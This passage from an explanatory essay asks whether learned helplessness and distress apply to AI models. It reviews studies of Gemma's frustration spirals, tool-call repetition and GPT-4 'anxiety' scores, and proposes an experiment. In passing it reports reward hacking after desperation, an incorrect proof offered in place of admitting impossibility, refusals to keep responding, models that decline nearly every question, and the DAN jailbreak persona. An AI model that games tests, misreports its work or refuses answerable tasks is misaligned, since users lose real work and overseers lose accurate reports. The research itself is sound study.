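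Neither task was possible, so it is hard to tell whether distress impaired performance. The incorrect proof is the more likely case of impairment, since the model could have reported that the inequality was unprovable. Anthropic found that signs of desperation sometimes came before reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in a test. In one pattern, the desperation readings rose as a model kept failing a test and dropped once it had cheated. This would be a real effect on behaviour, but a purposeful one, more like an animal finding an unintended way out of the box than one that lies down in it.

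Mythos Preview's tone was consistently neutral in actual use. Repeated failure was the only regular cause of negative wording, and in those cases users had often criticised the model too.

### Gemma and repeated rejection

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied failure combined with criticism. They gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer except the last, in conversations of three to eight turns. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution, while others were ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. The rejections were neutral, aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Each model produced 4,000 responses.

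Claude Sonnet 4, another of Anthropic's models, scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. A score of 1 or 2 meant little more than an apology, 5 or more meant strong negative emotion, and 9 or 10 meant an incoherent breakdown. In one response at the top of the scale, the model wrote that it was breaking down and ended with rows of sad faces. As a check, GPT-5-mini, a model from another company, rescored 260 responses. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79, and 78% of the scores were within one point of each other.

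Over eight turns on an impossible puzzle, the average distress score of the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma, Google's open model family, rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of these conversations reached 5 or more. Google's commercial model Gemini Flash also produced long passages of self-criticism, though it stayed coherent. For every model outside these two families, fewer than 1% of conversations reached 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most emotional response was calm arithmetic with one word in capitals.

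The models could not control the rejections, since no answer would have satisfied the user. But Soligo and colleagues scored the wording of the responses, not the quality of the work, and an impossible puzzle can't show whether a model has become worse at solving puzzles. When Gemma said it was giving up and answered "no solution", it was correct. Hiroto and Seligman's students went on to anagrams that they could have solved, and a comparable test would give Gemma a solvable puzzle after seven rejections. Responses at the very top of the scale do show impairment, because the text becomes incoherent. There were also a few refusals, as when Gemini Flash wrote that it would no longer respond to messages calling it wrong.

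### Where Gemma's distress comes from

Soligo and colleagues compared models before and after the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Before those stages, a model doesn't reliably follow a conversation, so they started each response with a passage for the model to continue. The passages came from Gemma's distressed responses, which another model had reworded to remove Gemma's style. Some passages ended early, while the text was still neutral.

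The predictors from three families behaved much alike. After assistant training, Gemma became more prone to distress, while Alibaba's Qwen and the open model OLMo became less so. When the passage was still neutral, 6% of Gemma's continuations became strongly frustrated, compared with 2% for its own predictor and none for the other two assistants. This suggests that Gemma's tendency is in its weights and that much of it came from assistant training. The difference is modest, though, at about 30 responses out of 500 compared with 10, and the neutral passages came from only ten puzzles, with 50 continuations of each. Nobody outside Google can tell which part of the training was responsible.

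The researchers then tried to remove the tendency by telling Gemma in its prompts that it was naturally calm and that either solving a puzzle or proving it impossible would count as a win. This cut the average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of the responses still scored 5 or more.

Changing the weights worked far better. Soligo and colleagues paired 280 frustrated responses with calm ones to the same puzzles and used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the calm response in each pair more likely and the frustrated one less likely. After one pass through the pairs, the share of strongly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without number puzzles. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning did not fall. Training on 650 calm responses alone had failed.

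The evidence suggests that the new training did more than teach Gemma to hide its distress. A measure of emotional content in the middle layers of the network also fell, even when the researchers had Gemma process highly frustrated text. Training only the last layers, which are closest to the output, did little to reduce the distressed wording.

The treatment prevented spirals but did not reliably stop those already under way. When a response began with a long, extremely distressed passage, 38% of the treated model's continuations were still strongly frustrated, about as many as for the original predictor. No model recovered consistently. So the weights determine how readily a model starts to write this way, and the text already in the context helps keep it going. A new conversation would start without that text, whereas Speransky's dog was still disturbed in its sessions weeks after the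 Leningrad flood.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

An AI agent uses a tool by writing a short command, known as a call. If the call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the call and its error message to the context and has the model continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record of failure makes a model less likely to write the same call again. It made the same call more likely in all six small models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.7 billion weights.

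Gumaan set up a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars, and created failed calls by altering correct ones, for instance by leaving out a required detail. Gumaan then compared the probability that models would make the faulty call before and after the record of its failure appeared in the context. Among four possible calls, the probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. The models' single most likely output was never exactly the faulty call before the record appeared, but it was in 19% of cases afterwards.

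The record does two things, as it puts the text of the call into the context and also reports that the call failed. Gumaan separated these by adding a third version, in which the software acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked:

- Effect of copying = log P(call | neutral record) − log P(call | no record)
- Effect of the error message = log P(call | error record) − log P(call | neutral record)

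The two effects add up to the whole change. In the simulated office, copying accounted for 83% of it. The error message should have lowered the probability, but it raised it slightly, perhaps because it named the tool again. In a second test, on repairing short computer programs, error messages did make the models less likely to repeat the faulty program, but copying outweighed this effect by a wide margin.

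Most of the repetition appears even when nothing in the context reports a failure, so failure is not its main cause. Unlike this repetition, the fixations of Norman Maier's rats developed after many collisions with locked windows. The repetition also depends on the context and is not a lasting change in the model, because the weights stayed the same throughout. The weights contribute the general tendency to copy.

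Gumaan's remedies follow this division. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made no useful difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, and the models' most likely output was then almost never the exact faulty call. Software that blocked the exact text of a failed call also prevented verbatim repeats. But deleting the whole failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common as under the usual procedure. The model then faced the same context as before its mistake, so the weights were responsible for the repeats in that case.

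Larger models copied less. The smallest repeated the faulty call exactly in 43% of cases, while two others never did. Gumaan fitted a line suggesting that the effect would vanish at about 38 billion weights, but warned against relying on that figure because leaving out one model at a time gave estimates from 20 to 79 billion. The result is weak evidence about the much larger systems behind commercial agents.

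Copying may also contribute to the more emotional episodes. Each 48 in a thrashing transcript could make the next one more likely, and each apology from Gemma could make further apologies more likely. That would explain why no model reliably recovered from a distressed beginning, though imitation of the way frustrated people write might also explain it. Researchers could test the copying explanation by repeating Soligo and colleagues' experiment with all seven rejections but with calm replies in place of Gemma's earlier ones. If the frustration still rose, the repeated rejection would be driving it, and if it stayed low, much of the rise would have come from Gemma's own words.

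## What would make the comparison with AI apt?

A comparison between a passive AI system and a helpless dog is apt if similar causes produced both states and the same theory explains both. Similar behaviour alone is weaker evidence of such a state in a language model than in an animal, because the model learned from text that describes how anxious, depressed and helpless people behave. None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber reviewed tested whether a language model was merely continuing such text. An experiment on helplessness could test this, and most of it would need only small models and careful controls.

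### How researchers judge animal models

Researchers who study depression in rats have a similar problem, since a rat that fails to escape shock may have little in common with a depressed patient. The psychologist Paul Willner proposed three tests in *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984):

- Predictive validity: treatments that help patients also help the animal, and treatments that fail in patients fail in the animal.
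- Face validity: the animal's symptoms resemble those of patients.
- Construct validity: the same theory explains the animal's behaviour and the human disorder, including what causes them.

Willner reviewed 18 animal models, and only six could potentially pass all three tests. He rated learned helplessness in rats among the top four overall. In *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, Hein van den Berg (2022) explains the rating by noting that several kinds of antidepressant reverse helplessness, while the tested drugs that don't treat depression do not. Helpless animals also have many symptoms like those of depressed people, but these symptoms occur in other disorders too, and it is unclear which group of depressed patients they match.

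Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, divided these tests into nine narrower ones. Some, such as choosing a suitable species and strain or finding the same stress hormones, can't apply to a machine. But they argued that a cause can differ physically between animals and people if it means the same thing to both, much as a cat frightens a rodent and a white bear frightens a person. They also allowed the shared mechanism to be cognitive rather than biological.

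Schulz and Scheuber therefore think three parts of the comparison can carry over to a machine. The cause should convey the same information as the human cause, the process should be the same when described as steps that turn inputs into behaviour, and the state should respond the same way to changes in circumstances. On this view, an uncontrollable failure could stand in for an uncontrollable shock, because both show that one's actions make no difference.

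Substituting failure for shock favours the older theory of helplessness. The learned-expectation account needs only the information that failure provides. On the default-passivity account, prolonged shock causes the passivity, so a failure with no comparable effect leaves out the cause. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that their criteria assume, without testing, that the two events are equivalent.

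### Cause, alternatives and correspondence

Schulz and Scheuber propose three criteria for claiming that a machine's state matches a psychiatric process in people.

The cause criterion requires evidence that the machine's history changed it. A researcher can compare the machine with an identical copy that skipped the history, which is impossible with a dog. The researcher should also test whether the history changed what the machine can do, what it tends to do, or only its answers to a questionnaire, and whether the change survives into a new conversation. A temporary state can still be a useful model of a disorder. In 1958 Connell described 42 patients whose psychosis under amphetamine looked just like paranoid schizophrenia. In later experiments on volunteers, amphetamine psychosis went away within days of stopping the drug, but it became a model of schizophrenia because the same medicines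 relieved both.

The alternatives criterion requires ruling out explanations that involve no process shared with people. Neuropsychologists do something similar when a patient scores badly on a memory test, since the patient may not be trying. They may add a recognition test with two possible answers to each question. A score far below chance suggests that the patient knows the right answers and is avoiding them. For a machine, the other explanations include a questionnaire that works only for people, a biased scorer, and general damage from training.

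The correspondence criterion requires the state to fit one theory of the human process better than rival theories. Schulz and Scheuber's model for this is the experiment in which Amat and colleagues silenced rats' prefrontal cortex, because the two theories of helplessness predicted different results.

### GPT-4 and the trauma stories

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about how anxious a person feels at the moment. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", and total scores run from 20 to 80. In people, a score of 45 or more indicates high anxiety.

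| What GPT-4 read before each item | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 |
| A first-person story of a trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush | 67.8 |
| A trauma story, then a relaxation exercise | 44.4 |

Two neutral texts, one about parliaments with two chambers and one from a vacuum cleaner manual, had much weaker effects. Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" as a metaphor and that language models do not experience emotions as people do. But they also describe the exercises as a way of managing the model's negative emotional states.

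GPT-4 might simply have given the answers that usually follow such a story. Each questionnaire item went to the model in a separate request that repeated the whole story, so no state could build up from one item to the next. GPT-4 also wrote the first drafts of the stories and exercises, and two of the researchers then edited them.

Schulz and Scheuber propose testing this explanation with a forecast. The researcher shows the texts to language models from other developers, tells them what the experiment will measure, and asks each to predict the scores twice, once for a person who has read the texts and once for a model. If the forecasts match the results, the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a good continuation of the text.

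Schulz and Scheuber had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B forecast the results of the GPT-4 study, which all three said they did not know. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of the rise in scores after the stories and the fall after the exercises, but not the score for each text. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on these models and on GPT-4o, a later model from GPT-4's developer, scores rose and fell in the same way. However, scores no longer fell after the vacuum cleaner manual, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell further after the relaxation exercises than any of the models had predicted.

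A successful forecast doesn't prove that GPT-4 lacked an anxiety-like state. Most people could predict that a person would feel anxious after reading about an ambush, and the person's anxiety would still be real. The forecast matters because a language model could produce the expected answers without being anxious, and we have no independent reason to think it is anxious. The experiment therefore gives little evidence either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5's unexpectedly large fall deserves further study, but a forecast can also fail because the forecasting models predict poorly or are sensitive to wording.

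### Told copies

Forecasts work only when the cause is a text that another model can read. For reward training, Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which is an untrained copy with the training examples or a description of the training in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the training was enough, and the experiment can't show that the training did anything more. Normal behavior in the told copy is evidence that the training mattered, as long as the copy can use such descriptions on some other task, which a very small model may be unable to do.

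In people, experience and description can have different effects. Olsson and Phelps (2004) taught people to fear a face by shocking them after it appeared, by letting them watch someone else get the shocks, or by telling them that shocks would follow it. All three groups reacted when they could see the face. When it appeared too briefly to see consciously, the group that had only been told did not react. Similarly, a copy of an AI model that is only told about the training might behave like the trained model on one test and differently on another, so the comparison needs more than one test.

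Comparing the model with a told copy doesn't rule out the possibility that rewards have strengthened a character the model learned from text. Schulz and Scheuber mention a model that developers rewarded for giving incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, it began to name characters such as DAN, a persona that users invented to get round models' safety rules. Random penalties might bring out a defeated, hopeless character in the same way. One check is to ask a copy that hasn't had the penalty training to play that character and see whether it becomes similarly passive. A stronger check is to repeat the training on a system that has never learned from language and so has no such characters.

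### The 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 published studies, 31 of which used a psychiatric term for a machine.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Own data counted against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study. Most studies used an identical copy for comparison, but they usually measured only a questionnaire score or some other output. None of the studies of machines trained on text used a forecast or a told copy. In twelve of the thirteen studies whose own data counted against them, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content could produce at least part of the effect. Instructions can also suggest the result less obviously. In *Can large language models develop gambling addiction?* (2026),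 chatbots placed their own bets on a losing slot machine, and half of the prompts included a statement that it might have hidden patterns. The chatbots' reasoning showed an illusion of control most clearly under those prompts.

The text explanation does not apply to nine of the studies, because the systems had never learned from text or because every condition used the same input. These states are real changes, but nobody has matched them to a theory of a human disorder. Only three studies compared a named theory with its rivals, and all three comparisons were inconclusive.

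One of the three was Schulz's own experiment with yoked copies. Schulz and Scheuber rated it like the rest and classed it as untested against the text explanation because it had no told copy. Including one's own work is a conflict of interest, but this rating did not favour Schulz's experiment.

The larger weakness is that language models did the coding and no person checked it. Claude Opus 5.5 rated every study, and GPT-6 Astra independently rated them again. They put 41 of the 43 studies in the same class but agreed less often on the alternatives criterion. Two models can share a misunderstanding, so their agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that the ratings are correct. The absence of forecasts and told copies is more secure than the other counts, because a reader can check it without much judgement. The collection is also incomplete for AI safety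 and for agents that learn by trial and error, fields that seldom use psychiatric terms.

### The case for language models as experimental subjects

Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology have argued for using language models in research on mental disorders. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026), they tested six models and described the models' reactions as metaphorical. They used short scenarios to induce states such as sadness and anxiety, asked the models to rate how strong each state was, and found that a mindfulness text lowered the ratings.

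Their main argument is an analogy with animal models. Schulz and Scheuber summarise it with the example of schizophrenia, for which a rodent can be a useful model even though it may not have delusions as patients do. Language models also have practical advantages, since a researcher can return one to its starting state and reuse it. Newswav's *Could AI transform mental health research?* reports the group's view that animals don't capture the complexity and subjectivity of human behaviour, and quotes Wekenborg's suggestion that language models could help researchers explore talk-based psychotherapy. Language models have a real advantage here, because rats can't take part in a conversation.

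The analogy breaks down because a language model, unlike a rat, has learned from writing about schizophrenia and helplessness. When a rat that has had inescapable shocks fails to escape, the failure must be due to something the shocks did to it. A language model that reports less sadness after a mindfulness exercise may be repeating the effect such exercises usually have in books. Wekenborg and colleagues accept that their models might be following expected narratives. In their data, the mindfulness text also cut ratings by more than half in models that had no induced state, so it can't have acted only on sadness or anxiety caused by the scenarios.

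Schulz and Scheuber suggest a more modest use for such pilots, which is to forecast how patients will respond. A language model doesn't need to be sad to predict which wording sad people will find helpful, and researchers can check its predictions against trials in people. This may be useful, but it treats the model as a source of informed predictions rather than as an experimental subject.

### An experiment on helplessness

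Schulz's yoked copies provide most of what an experiment on helplessness in AI would need. The main additions are a told copy, a test of whether the copies still try, and an intervention on which the two theories disagree. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Train several starting models separately and make identical copies of each. As in Schulz's second experiment, train them in pairs on identical answers written in advance, but with penalties in place of rewards. One copy's penalties depend on the answers, and the other gets as many at random.
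2. Give an unexposed reference copy no scores at all.
3. Give a told copy no training, but put the record of the random penalties in its context, as examples in one version and as a description in another.
4. Clear everything else except the weights and test all the copies on a task with different symbols, a different format and a different number of steps. A wrong attempt loses a little, a right one gains more, and passing scores zero. Record how often each copy tries, how well it does when it has to answer, and how quickly it learns.
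5. Try to reverse any passivity. Train some passive copies on a new game whose scores depend on the answers, and others on the same answers with random scores.

The copies in this design don't choose anything, which may matter. Schulz describes work by Ostrovski and colleagues, who trained a passive agent on the experience of an active one. The passive agent failed to learn the task, although it saw the same data. A second version of the experiment should therefore let the copies choose their own answers.

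A negative score isn't necessarily anything like a shock. Schulz's training method compared each game's score with the average of the other seven games in the batch, so if every game had lost a point, the rewards would not have changed the weights. A dog feels an inescapable shock whatever happened on other trials. To test default passivity fairly, the experimenter would need a training method in which a long run of penalties has an effect even when they are all equal. The experimenter should also show the copies their results as text during the game, so that they have some information about whether their answers matter.

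Comparing the copies described so far wouldn't distinguish between the two theories, just as comparing the three groups of dogs in 1967 didn't. Distinguishing between them requires a counterpart to silencing the rats' prefrontal cortex. The experimenter would look for internal activity that differs between copies with and without control, then repeat the training on fresh copies with that activity suppressed.

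| Copy | Learned expectation | Default passivity | Control only helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | Tries | Tries | Tries |
| Control | Tries | Tries | Tries and learns faster |
| No control | Gives up | Gives up | Like the unexposed copy |
| Control, signal suppressed | Tries | Gives up | Like the unexposed copy |
| No control, signal suppressed | Tries | Gives up | Like the unexposed copy |

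The learned-expectation account predicts that suppressing the signal will protect the copy without control, if that copy needs the signal to learn that its answers make no difference. If the suppressed copies give up anyway, including the one whose answers worked, the result favours default passivity. This would be surprising, because nobody has built into these models a passive reaction to penalties or a way for control to hold it back. The last column describes the pattern in Schulz's small models.

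Other results would support neither theory. If the copies with control gave up too, the penalties themselves would probably be the cause, as in the models that learned to decline nearly every question. If the copies without control tried but did badly, or failed even when they had to answer, the training would have damaged their abilities instead of making them passive.

If a told copy gave up, that would make the experiment uninformative, but it would not refute the learned-expectation account. People can also learn that they lack control by being told so, and Hiroto's students did badly after the experimenter told them that the task was a matter of chance. The experimenter would have to rely on the suppressed copies to separate that kind of learning from text continuation.

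The reversal test would add a comparison that was missing when Seligman and colleagues pulled the dogs across the barrier. If only the copies whose answers worked recovered, control would have restored them. If the copies with random scores also recovered, practice would be enough. Helplessness in dogs can fade with time, but it could not fade that way in the copies, because their weights stay fixed between sessions.

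The search for the signal is the step most likely to fail. Schulz and Scheuber note that current networks rarely have parts that researchers can cleanly separate, because their internal representations overlap. If the search fails, the experiment could still show whether lack of control makes a model passive, but not which theory of the dogs' behavior applies.

### Would a positive result be emotional?

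Calling a model's state emotional would take more evidence, because a model could expect its actions to be useless without being in anything like an emotional state. Applying Frijda's view of emotion as readiness to act would require several unrelated tasks, some with penalties and some with only rewards. A copy of the model that gave up whenever penalties were possible but readily took free points would resemble the helpless dogs that ran out when a door opened, whereas a copy that did less of everything would look more like a damaged system.

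Internal measurements could help if they do more than detect emotional words. If a pattern of activity appeared in the passive copies, and strengthening it in a fresh copy caused the same passivity, the pattern would be part of the cause. But researchers often find such patterns by having a model read stories about an emotion. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the pattern's content then comes from text, even if the experimenter adds it directly to the network's activity. It would be better to find the pattern by comparing copies that had control with copies that didn't, and only then check whether it resembles a pattern for fear or despair.

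None of this would show that the model feels anything, but Hebb's definition of emotion did not require that of animals either. It is also difficult to call the state a disorder, because both of Wakefield's requirements, harm and dysfunction, are hard to apply to a machine. Schulz and Scheuber deliberately leave open whether a machine can be harmed, and natural selection did not shape language models. A developer's purpose could set the standard for dysfunction instead. A model that declined questions it could answer would then be malfunctioning, but the harm might fall only on its users.
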